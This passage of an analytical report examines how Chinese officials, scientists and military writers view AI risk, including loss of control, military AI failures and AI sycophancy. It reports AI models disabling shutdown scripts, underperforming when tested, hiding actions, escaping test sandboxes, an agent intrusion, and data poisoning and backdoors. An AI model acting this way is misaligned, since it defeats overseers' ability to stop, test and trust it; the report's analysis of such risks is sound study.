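American politicians also describe the other country as the danger. Hu wrote his July commentary in reply to Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who had called the United States the "superhero" of global AI and China the "supervillain". Hu also reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the greatest risk was China taking the lead, rather than safety or unemployment. Chen Qingrui reported that in September House Speaker Mike Johnson called losing the American edge a "national security threat". Hostile newspapers chose these quotations to make Washington look bad, but the remarks closely resemble what Chinese outlets write about the United States.

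More detailed American warnings concern what China might do in future. In July Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, argued in Foreign Affairs that China was close to having a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. According to Huanqiu, he warned that China might use advanced AI over Taiwan, and that it and other countries could cheaply threaten water, power and transport systems. Wang Yiwei called this a thief crying "stop thief", saying there were already countless reports of the US military using AI models in Iran. That doesn't answer Sulmeyer, because American use of AI in one war doesn't show what China could do in another. But Wang had a point about the evidence, because the public knows far more about American use of AI in combat than about Chinese use.

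The biggest difference is that American journalists investigate their own military. Bloomberg, the New York Times and Newsweek have published damaging accounts of AI in the Iran war, and Chinese outlets reuse such work. No Chinese newspaper could examine a failed PLA targeting system this way. American military AI may therefore look worse than Chinese military AI because more of its failures become public. American descriptions of China also vary more. Researchers such as Bresnick and the team at RAND have written at length about the PLA's difficulties with AI, and their accounts match neither the "supervillain" that American politicians describe nor the responsible power that Chinese newspapers describe.

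Western reporters can also misjudge Chinese attitudes to AI in general. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report by Lily Kuo published in the Straits Times, suggested that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by simply pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and rounding up those responsible. That may well describe official confidence in state control. But the photo caption said that doomsday warnings felt "remote and distinctly Western" to many in China, which is hard to reconcile with the nine-country survey unless people can agree that AI might endanger humanity and still give it little thought.

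### What the coverage reveals about belief

Beijing loses nothing by condemning American military AI. Chinese leaders would approve of CCTV's report on Minab whether they were terrified of such weapons or wanted the same weapons and merely hoped to embarrass a rival, so the report is weak evidence of what they believe. Jiang's warning has the same problem, because Jiang was answering a question about the Pentagon.

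Statements that don't help the writer's case are more informative. The "Cold War script" commentary treated loss of control as a real danger, although calling it a fantasy would have made it easier to attack Amodei. Similarly, Wang Yiwei mentioned the security risks of open-source models while defending Chinese AI, although he didn't need to. These remarks show at least that the authorities allow people to acknowledge these dangers in Chinese, but not how seriously anyone in power takes them.

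CCTV's concern about algorithms would look much more like a principle if it held when caution was inconvenient for Beijing. For example, if a PLA drone killed Chinese soldiers because its software misidentified them, CCTV could question that software as sharply as it questioned Maven. Without such a case, its coverage shows which fears of military AI the state finds useful to broadcast, though some of those fears may also be sincere.

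## How Chinese officials and scientists understand AI escaping human control

TC260, a Chinese committee that writes cybersecurity standards, published its own warning about AI escaping human control on 14 September 2026, the same day China's foreign ministry criticised American "fear-mongering". The committee drafted the document under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and released it at the opening of National Cybersecurity Week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Chinese officials have described loss of control in increasing detail since 2024, but they have placed few binding duties on the companies that could cause it.

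### Three versions of one framework

For years, Chinese leaders called for AI that was "safe, reliable and controllable". The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, judged from the context that they mainly meant national security and China's own control over the technology. Scientists worried about catastrophe before officials did, and the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote and lectured about the risk. The first hint of such concerns in policy came in September 2021, in ethical norms issued by an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology, and later documents are more explicit.

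| Document | Danger | Response | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 (September 2024) | A future AI might gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control | Governments, companies and researchers should coordinate on safety | Voluntary |
| National emergency plan (revised 2025) | AI safety, among many other kinds of emergency | Officials should prepare and respond | Binds officials |
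| Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | The same as in 2024, after a sudden "leap" in intelligence | Preventing loss of control becomes a principle of governance | Voluntary |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | "Operational loss of control", as well as hacking and poisoned data | Developers should be able to detect, block and recover from bad behaviour | Official guidelines |
| Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Models that resist shutdown, deceive testers or speed up their own development | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Voluntary |

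TC260 wrote the first framework partly for diplomatic reasons, to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments, companies and researchers (SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a European standards office's English edition). It said only that a struggle with AI for control could not be ruled out. A year later the scenario was more specific, and an expert commentary on the CAC's website said the new principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, including AI "breaking loose" (The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also reports growing concern about the abuse of open-source models.

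Unlike the two earlier versions, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites things that models have reportedly already done. It describes models that were ordered to shut down but disabled the shutdown script so they could finish their task. Other models noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of a test environment to get a better score and ended up inside real computer systems. The framework concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a model and to trust a safety test.

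They also discuss recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then does the same. They think AI already shows this "self-accelerating" tendency, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction go beyond what humans can foresee and control. They want researchers to work on common norms for "catastrophic risks". But in the same paragraph they call innovation and development the first priority, and they don't propose slowing down anywhere in their principles.

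### What companies must actually do

Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law professor, explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark for overseeing AI products. A company that ignores it breaks no law, but may find it harder to get official approval later.

The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents come closer to regulation, because the CAC issued them jointly with other agencies. They leave the user with the final say over an agent's decisions. If a factory's AI agent picks a supplier, for example, a manager must be able to overrule it. This is a sensible safeguard against ordinary mistakes but a weak one against the deceptive behaviour that TC260 describes, since a manager can only overrule decisions they know about.

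Chinese standards also let developers hire outside assessors. Anthropic has advocated putting independent monitors inside AI companies, but Chinese officials have not proposed this. A general AI law is still some way off. In August, Sun Xiaobo, a foreign ministry official, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation.

The national emergency plan binds officials, not developers. Because it covers every kind of emergency, it is better evidence that the state considers AI a hazard than that anyone knows how to handle a rogue model. In July 2026, Xi Jinping still said in Shanghai that "we should put in place" early warning and emergency response systems for AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

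### Control by whom?

Xi used the phrase 失控 (loss of control) in that speech, at the World AI Conference. Rebecca Arcesati, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was the first time he is known to have mentioned the risk about AI specifically. In January he had raised it at a Politburo meeting about future technologies in general.

Arcesati doubts that Xi shares Western safety researchers' worry about misaligned AI. When Chinese officials call a technology "controllable", they may mean that the Party controls its output, that hackers can't get into it or that Chinese companies make it. The day before Xi's speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay that defined human control as preserving people's own judgment and power. By that definition, people who let an AI do all their thinking could lose control even if it does exactly what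 they ask.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gives priority to other risks. In an essay of 13 September 2026 he listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security. He warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. He also feared that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, notes that Chen proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but not slowing AI development. Lee concludes that the Chinese debate is about control versus speed, rather than safety versus speed as in America. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) can blur this distinction because it means both "safety" and "security".

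Lee's distinction fits Chen's essay well, but it fits a mid-November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the same theory journal, less well. The article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. This warning concerns the AI's own goals rather than dissidents or foreign spies. The China specialist Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). The article did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Still, it makes it harder to argue that the Party means only political control.

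Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests in DigiChina's forum that the subject became so prominent in 2026 partly because Chinese models are now near the frontier. In Lu's account, Chinese decision-makers saw the safety of the most advanced models as a distant problem while their own models lagged. A country that wants to lead on AI governance also has to address other countries' concerns. Lu leaves open how sincere the change is, and notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

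### Scientists who warn of catastrophe

Several prominent scientists help lead China's AI safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association. One is Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In June 2025 he warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and called for attention to existential risks. Another is Zeng Yi, who told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He said humanity had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humans. In April 2026 he said scientists had no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough.

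These quotations come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, and it chose statements that suggest China would cooperate. The memo shows that some eminent Chinese scientists hold these views, but not that most do. It also slightly overstates the evidence by counting the policy scholar Xue Lan among those who fear deadly superhuman AI. In the remark it quotes, he complains that international agreements are fragmented.

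Yao has also signed joint statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the signatories proposed that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. TC260 described a similar danger six months later, though this doesn't prove that the scientists persuaded the officials.

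Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety, have turned such concerns into a framework for managing frontier risks. It sets "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable danger. The framework draws on what the laboratory calls the AI-45° Law, under which each gain in capability should come with an equal gain in safety. The name refers to the diagonal on a graph of capability against safety. Nobody has a unit for safety, so the law is imprecise, but managers can still tell that a laboratory is breaking it if its models get much better while its safeguards stay the same.

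People closer to the Party also discuss the worst case. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, argued in a 2025 paper that the state should plan for an AI "Chernobyl accident". Weng thinks earlier Chinese research treated AI as an ordinary social risk. The paper proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems like those engineers build into dangerous plants.

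Lee thinks these people have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Companies also have more pressing worries. A Chinese developer could get into trouble immediately if its chatbot insults the leadership, but regulators are unlikely to punish it soon for failing to prepare for superintelligence. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the safety commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit, although others later joined a domestic pledge. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results.

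### Reasons for doubt

Chinese sceptics disagree with the American warnings for different reasons. Eric Xu, rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". The column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) treats this as an argument for a more dangerous race. But Xu was also making a factual claim, which was reasonable while most known incidents involved American models.

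In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a sealed-off test environment belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute. In a DeepSeek paper, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his co-authors warn that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy". Exploiting a loophole in a test is far less serious than taking over the world, but it is the same kind of behaviour that alarmed Americans.

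A China Daily (2026) columnist raises a more philosophical objection, that "doomers" credit AI with sinister intentions when it is only doing what people programmed it to do. This works well against stories about chatbots that flatter their users or declare their love, but less well against reports of models disabling their own shutdown scripts. Engineers train modern AI on examples and goals rather than writing out each action, so what it learns can surprise them. A model can be dangerous without malice if it treats shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its task.

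Other technologists accept that AI will become extremely powerful but fear its owners more than the AI. In a post that went viral in September, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu guessed that within a year AI would write kernels, the low-level code he specialises in, as well as he does. He saw two possible futures, communism or a world like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few companies keep the best AI and everyone else has weak versions. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Liu compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Readers were overwhelmingly supportive.

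Liu's comparison is absurd, but his worry about concentrated power is serious, and many Western critics share it. His solution is to give everyone cheap, open models, but that makes loss of control harder to prevent. TC260 points out that people can remove the safeguards from an open model, and that its maker can't repair every copy once a flaw is found.

### "AI-pilled, but not AGI-pilled"

Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, sums up Chinese priorities as "AI-pilled, but not AGI-pilled". To be AGI-pilled is to be convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. According to ifeng's *斯坦福调查显示：84%中国受访者对AI感到兴奋，美国比例仅为38%* (2026), Chan means that China takes AI very seriously but has not made AGI its only central goal, and concentrates on putting AI into factories, schools, hospitals and laboratories. If he is right, Chinese leaders may pay less attention to the risk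 of superintelligence escaping control partly because they aren't organising their economy around building it.

The Chinese government is promoting the widespread use of AI. Under its "AI+" programme, it aims to raise the adoption of AI agents and new smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China's latest Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI a main development strategy, and local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

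The phrase fits the leading companies much less well. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many Westerners underestimate China's progress in this work, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. jacquesthibs therefore suggests that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect AI to match people but think less about what happens after that. ASI is artificial superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any human.

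Even this may be out of date. In June 2026 Fudan University published Yang (2026) in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, with contributors from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China Electronics Standardization Institute. Chinese institutions evidently consider superintelligence a respectable subject, whether or not anyone there is trying to build it.

Adoption targets also don't rule out state interest in AGI, because the same chips, engineers and power stations serve both purposes. A government could want AI in every factory now and AGI later. A decision to move scarce chips from factories and hospitals to the best laboratories would be clearer evidence of a state race to AGI. Until such evidence appears, Chan's phrase fairly summarizes Beijing's public plans, though it is a poor guide to what Zhipu or DeepSeek is doing.

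### Whether the state could pull the plug

According to Business Report's *The US and China diverge*, which summarises a New York Times report, China has generally seen AI as a manageable technology whose benefits outweigh its risks. The confidence that Beijing could cut off a rogue system has some basis, because data centres need electricity and network connections, and the Chinese state has great power over both. After riots in Xinjiang in 2009, it kept most of the region off the internet for about ten months. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia thinks this centralised authority may make China better able than the United States to respond to an AI disaster.

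If a model in a data centre in Hangzhou started breaking into other companies' computers, Chinese officials could have the building disconnected within the hour, more easily than any American official could, provided that engineers noticed at once and the model existed nowhere else. But if the model behaved well whenever it was being watched, people might have no reason to act until it had copied itself elsewhere. TC260 warns of this danger with its examples of models that deceive testers and escape from test environments.

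Chinese police also couldn't switch off copies of an open-weight Chinese model running abroad, where anyone can download and use one. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to analyse a July 2026 intrusion into its systems by OpenAI's agents. The police couldn't switch off an American system that attacked China from American servers either. An internet blackout might keep that system out, but it wouldn't stop a model already running inside China.

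If AI agents reach 90% adoption, cutting them off could also stop hospitals, deliveries and payments. Officials would hesitate, especially if they weren't sure that anything was wrong, and a few hours' delay could be enough for a fast-moving system to escape control. A determined Chinese state could probably shut down present models, but its power would be much less reliable against a more capable system that hid its intentions. According to The News International, Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told the Guardian that neither government seems ready for a real loss of control.

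### Whether American warnings are a trick

Several American warnings about AI came in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that no other human activity posed this level of danger, as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Days later, Amodei proposed a slowdown, and Global Times called his proposal a "Cold War script".

Chinese critics who suspected a plan to hold China back could point to real evidence. Amodei wrote that he wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", and some analysts already regard the chip controls he supports as a slowdown imposed on China alone. Other American companies have profited from describing China as a threat. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Palantir and Scale AI used Chinese competition to argue for a bigger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's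 AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.

Some of the criticism comes from outside China. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the American newsletter ChinAI, objects that Anthropic's case for chip controls depends on powerful AI arriving soon. If such AI takes more than a decade, the controls may mostly push China into making its own advanced chips. It also accuses Anthropic of using a sense of emergency for its own purposes.

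However, this evidence is about what Amodei and some companies want, and it doesn't show that they made up the danger. Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of caring more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. That would be an odd accusation to make in a campaign to preserve their lead. Anthropic also described existential risks to investors in the prospectus for its share offering, where a company has little reason to frighten people needlessly. And Donald Trump, who wants to outpace China, called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings are an American plot against it.

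Zhang has a convincing explanation for the misunderstanding. Political analysts in Beijing study American companies' balance sheets and opinion polls and look for a coordinated plan against China, so they tend to miss Americans' sincere beliefs and bitter quarrels with one another. Amodei can sincerely hold both a fear of AI and a wish for China to lose, but when Zhang told a Chinese acquaintance in the AI world that Amodei simply believes democracies should win because AI will be so powerful, the acquaintance was baffled that there was nothing more to it.

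Version 3.0 of TC260's framework treats loss of control and export controls as separate matters. It discusses models that refused to shut down, and a few paragraphs later lists export controls by "individual countries" as a threat to China's AI supply chain. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. Much of the dispute is about who sets the terms. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) describes Beijing as wanting an equal say when countries set standards for AI.

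## The failures of military AI that Chinese military writers warn about

Chinese military writers mostly warn about AI that doesn't work, while civilian officials and scientists in China have begun to describe AI that resists shutdown or deceives its testers. The military writers warn that a system may learn from bad data, mistake a decoy for a tank or give commanders the answers they want. Most of them still expect AI to help the PLA win wars.

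### What the PLA hopes to gain

Speed is the main attraction of military AI. Planners call the steps from finding a target to destroying it a kill chain. Wang and colleagues found that PLA Daily published one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen kill chains. In one of them, Gao Kai and Chen Liang of an air defence brigade proposed a system that resembles a ride-hailing app. Headquarters would post a live list of targets instead of assigning them to units in advance. Software would then estimate which missile battery, aircraft or drone could best hit each target and assign the target to it.

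Other writers, such as Major General Zeng Haiqing, hope that swarms of cheap drones will divide up their tasks and overwhelm an enemy's defences. In January 2026 state television reported that researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology were testing swarm software, and that one operator could control more than 200 drones. Army, navy and air force units say they already use AI for routine work such as managing warehouses. But in material up to July 2025, Wang and colleagues found no published results from AI that speeds up combat decisions or coordinates groups of machines.

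For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), the Japanese colonel Takagi read the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023 and found that 132 discussed AI. The most common topic was helping commanders make decisions (40 articles). Others included unmanned weapons (27), influencing what people think (14) and understanding the battlefield (10). One idea was to fill the deep sea with unmanned craft that attack ships from below, so that a weaker navy could challenge a stronger one.

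Some Chinese military writers remain enthusiastic about AI. In PLA Daily on 24 November 2026, Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng wrote that AI could work out an enemy commander's habits from a mass of intercepted messages. They also expected a network of soldiers, drones and command posts to keep fighting after losing its headquarters, because each part could observe and judge for itself.

### Three reviews of Chinese military writing

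Most of what outsiders know about the warnings comes from three reviews, which drew on different kinds of text.

| Review | Material | Main warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Bresnick | 130 journal articles on military AI, 2020–2022, of which 59 discuss obstacles | Untrustworthy AI, scarce data, hacking, weak sensors and radio links, poor testing |
| Takagi | About 370 theory articles in PLA Daily, 2023, of which 132 discuss AI | Weapons out of control, biased data, accidental wars, breaches of the laws of war |
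| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 journal articles and news items, January 2024–July 2025 | Scarce data, untrained officers, hacking, deception, new kinds of error |

Bresnick, Takagi, and Wang and colleagues all found Chinese military writers who worried about bad data, enemy interference and misjudgments by AI. They differ on how common it was for writers to fear that war could start or spread by accident. Most of the writers Bresnick cites thought new technology could upset the balance between major powers, and Takagi found similar fears, but Wang and colleagues found few.

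The choice of texts probably explains much of this. Bresnick searched a Chinese journal database for AI together with "weapon", "nuclear weapons", "deterrence" or "strategic stability", so he was bound to find people who write about those subjects. Wang and colleagues reviewed 16 journals, many of them technical. The PLA doesn't publish all 16, and the researchers chose some because PLA-affiliated scientists often write for them. When full texts weren't online, they relied on abstracts or summaries, which often leave out an author's doubts. Their review is therefore better evidence of what Chinese military engineers are building than of what Chinese strategists fear.

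### An army without recent wars

A machine-learning system finds patterns in examples and applies them to new cases, so it needs examples that resemble those cases. The PLA has few examples from real combat because China has not fought a war for more than four decades, and some of the writers Bresnick studied complained that exercises lack the scale and intensity of war. An AI trained on exercises might learn to expect enemy ships to keep to a timetable and leave their radios on. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy also complained that some military data exists only on paper, so other units can't train their systems on it.

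Fighting a war wouldn't entirely solve this. Many systems learn from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "tank" or "truck". PLA Daily writers pointed out in 2023 that intercepted messages and reconnaissance pictures arrive without labels, and that enemy camouflage mixes false data with true. If an analyst labels an inflatable decoy as a tank, the software will learn to mistake decoys for tanks.

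According to Wang and colleagues, data is especially scarce under water, where sensors work poorly, and for complex air combat. They propose collecting more of it, creating artificial data in simulations and designing algorithms that learn from few examples. Artificial data is easy to produce once the simulator exists, but it contains only the enemy tactics that the simulator's programmers thought of.

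### Advice that nobody can check

Bresnick lists 20 examples of complaints about untrustworthy AI, and eight of them concern explainability, meaning people's ability to see why a system reached its conclusion. If an AI recommends shelling a hill, it may have detected a radar there, or it may only have learned that enemy guns are usually on hills. A commander who can't tell which has to trust the advice blindly or ignore it. Some Chinese writers worry about soldiers who trust such systems too much, and others about soldiers who won't use them at all.

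The same weakness makes failures in unfamiliar conditions hard to predict. PLA Daily writers noted that current methods find correlations rather than causes, and a correlation can disappear when the enemy, the weather or the terrain changes. Software that has learned to recommend hills may keep doing so after the enemy moves its guns into the valleys. Chinese experts also concede that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and that a drone that passes tests on its own must be tested again in a swarm. They say the consequences of failure could include attacks on civilians and the PLA's own troops.

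Some of these complaints are out of date. The Chinese writers Bresnick studied, writing before the end of 2022, thought AI struggled with abstract concepts and couldn't reason beyond mathematical calculations, which is no longer true of the best models. In 2023, PLA Daily writers believed that ChatGPT could give only random answers on military subjects missing from its training data. A more realistic danger is a fluent, plausible but false answer, known as a hallucination. By March 2025, Hu Jianxin was using that term in PLA Daily to warn readers about such answers.

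### An enemy who attacks the software

Wang and colleagues cite PLA writers who expect adversaries to cause errors in the PLA's systems by feeding them fake signals, maps and videos. Others worry about adversarial samples, which are inputs designed to make a neural network give the wrong output. For example, a pattern painted on the roof of a missile launcher might make a drone classify the launcher as a bus.

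Data poisoning damages a system earlier, while it is still being trained. If a spy added to the training data thousands of photographs of missile launchers labelled as cranes, the PLA might build a drone that ignored launchers. Tests that used the same data wouldn't reveal the fault. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that lets an attacker misuse a system later. Researchers at the PLA's Army Research Institute have developed a way to rate how vulnerable different PLA systems are to attack.

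Networks are another weak point. Writers cited in Bresnick's study recalled a 2011 cyberattack on American drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, and concluded that even the most advanced military can't keep every intruder out. An army with more data has more to protect, and it can't always tell whether an enemy is already inside its network, so officers may have reason to doubt a system that is working perfectly. Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie of the PLA's Army Engineering University add that an enemy could attack the computing centres and power plants that AI depends on instead of the software. Their article is about how to fight against AI, so this warning may also be advice to the PLA.

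Jamming can cut a drone off from its operators, and underwater vehicles can barely communicate over long distances. Some Chinese authors therefore want to give machines more autonomy. This would keep a drone useful after it loses contact, but nobody could then call it off.

### Officers who trust the machine too much

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's advice without checking it. PLA writers call a related danger the "information cocoon" (信息茧房), a term also used for social media feeds that show people only what they already like. An officer whose software always presents the same few patterns may stop looking for anything else. Wang and colleagues also found scholars who feared errors no human would make, because people seldom check for mistakes they can't imagine.

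More information doesn't necessarily lead to better command. Zeng and Li, whom Wang and colleagues quote, wrote in 2024 that AI might "change the nature of the fog of war" rather than remove it. In June 2026, Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao wrote in PLA Daily about "precise command", the use of detailed data to control units closely. They warned that commanders who insist on complete precision may misjudge the situation, miss their chance to act or stifle their subordinates' initiative. Another PLA Daily article, which People's Daily Online reprinted on 5 November, argued that technology had hidden uncertainty in every link of the command chain rather than removing it.

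Zhang and Meng see the same filtering as an advantage. They want algorithms to judge which information is reliable, discard the rest and rank what remains for commanders. That would relieve an overloaded staff, but the commander wouldn't know what the software had discarded. If it dismissed the only report of an enemy column as noise, relying on the filtered information would be more dangerous than working from the unsorted reports.

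The remedy these writers usually propose is training. One PLA Daily writer, Bu Qigeng, compared new equipment to a violin, whose sound depends on the player. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argued that because a model can't take responsibility, its users have to ask the right questions and know its limits. Other proposals include standard courses, a library of worked cases and temporary postings to large civilian projects that use AI.

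A more mundane risk is that ordinary soldiers will leak secrets to chatbots. In July 2026, He Jialong and Chen Xin wrote in PLA Daily about a young member of the People's Armed Police in Guangxi who wanted to improve his fitness scores. He was about to type his unit's training standards and scoring rules into an AI app when his platoon leader stopped him. The unit now issues cards on safe use, and one of its leaders said soldiers should use AI without "losing control" (失控), meaning without leaking secrets to an app. Officials use the same word for AI escaping human control.

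### AI that flatters its commander

On 9 June 2026, PLA Daily warned about AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear even when it is false. The newspaper considered this a "severe threat" and far more dangerous in war than in daily life, as Liu reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. PLA Daily attributed the tendency to how developers train models and to user feedback.

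Developers often ask people to compare two answers from a model, then train the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. People tend to like answers that agree with them. If they choose agreement over accuracy often enough, the training unintentionally makes the model more likely to agree.

PLA Daily was particularly concerned about the use of AI in command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming. Suppose a general is convinced that the enemy will land on a northern beach, and says so when asking an AI for an assessment, but satellite pictures show boats gathering in the south. A sycophantic model might stress the scraps of evidence for the north and dismiss the southern boats as a feint. When the staff use the model to draft a plan and test it in a wargame, the model might again assume a northern landing. The assessment, plan and wargame would all agree, but all three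 would rest on the general's first guess. PLA Daily warned that such distortions could lead to tactical and strategic miscalculations, heavier losses and collateral damage.

Human approval of the decision is a weak safeguard here. A commander who knows the ground may notice a nonexistent bridge in a model's output, but is much less likely to question output that confirms what they already believe. Commanders would do better to withhold their own opinion when they question the model, or to have another officer put the opposite case to the same model.

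The problem could be worse in an army whose officers already avoid bad news. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) describes a system in which subordinates filter intelligence to suit their leaders. AI could be a useful check on these subordinates if it reported accurately, but flattering answers would add to the distortion. As Liu summarises the article, PLA Daily blamed algorithms and user feedback but not the chain of command, which is much riskier for a writer in the PLA's own newspaper to criticise.

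Western researchers had described the danger a year earlier. *Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) examined how AI that helps armies choose targets and make plans might echo its users' mistaken views. Kwik recommends better design and better user training. The Asser Institute's summary of that work, also titled *Digital yes-men*, mentions that the Dutch army is developing its own chatbot for wartime use, DefGPT. PLA Daily's warning is very similar to Kwik's, but it is unknown whether its writers had read Kwik.

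### Warnings beside enthusiasm

No published study gives a ratio of warnings to enthusiasm in PLA writing about AI. The closest figure comes from Bresnick, who found that 59 of the 130 articles he reviewed (45%) discussed obstacles. But those obstacles include ordinary engineering problems such as slow data links, and PLA affiliates wrote only about a third of the articles. Takagi reports that "many" PLA Daily articles mentioned dangers but gives no count, and Wang and colleagues give no proportion.

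Recent publications are mostly enthusiastic about military AI. In August 2026 the journal *China Military Science* carried an article by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the Army Engineering University. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Zhu wanted the PLA to gather enormous amounts of combat data, use algorithms to produce the best plans and automate decisions in real time. Kang and Li, who warned about attacks on computing centres, teach at the same university. In another article in the journal, scholars from that university and the National University of Defense Technology recommended that people and machines make decisions together, with algorithms helping commanders process information and draw up plans.

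A PLA Daily article on training, reprinted on 17 September, opened with a fighter pilot in a simulator who gets a report immediately after finishing a difficult manoeuvre. In October, another writer in the newspaper began with Friedrich Engels's remark that new military technology forces changes in how armies fight, often against their commanders' will. In early November, a third article described studying how AI adds to combat power as key to gaining an advantage. The article on hidden uncertainty followed two days later. These pieces aren't a representative sample, but they show that the newspaper publishes both praise and caution without treating them as opposing camps.

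Takagi's reading of PLA Daily helps explain why the warnings don't lead to restraint. Some writers believed that AI's current faults would matter less once models had enough data and artificial neurons to develop new abilities. They compared the problems of conventional war to the horse manure that once covered London's streets, which stopped mattering when cars replaced carriages. The comparison is less reassuring than they intended, because cars brought crashes and smog. Takagi draws a comparison with the 1920s, when the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet and others claimed that bombers alone could break an enemy's will. In the Second World War, no country surrendered because of bombing alone.

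Takagi still concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware" of AI's dangers. The articles show that the PLA's writers are aware of them, but none of the three reviews could test whether the officers who buy and use these systems take the warnings seriously.

### "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI"

Most of the failures that PLA writers describe come from AI that isn't good enough for its job. In their January 2025 PLA Daily article, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng were concerned instead about AI that is too capable. They rejected the view that AI can only improve existing weapons, arguing that AGI would be different because it would react faster than people, know more and speed up scientific progress. They asked whether it would abolish war, become the ultimate deterrent, change the nature of war or overturn the theory of war.

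Rong and Hu began their discussion of whether AGI would abolish war with the historian Geoffrey Blainey's argument that wars begin when states misjudge each other's strength or will. If AGI predicted a war's outcome accurately, the weaker side might back down. Rong and Hu accepted that AGI would make fewer mistakes than people, but thought its predictions could make leaders overconfident and tempt them to gamble. They expected AGI's opacity, and people's lack of experience with it, to produce an "artificial intelligence fog". They also feared that countries would use immature systems in battle.

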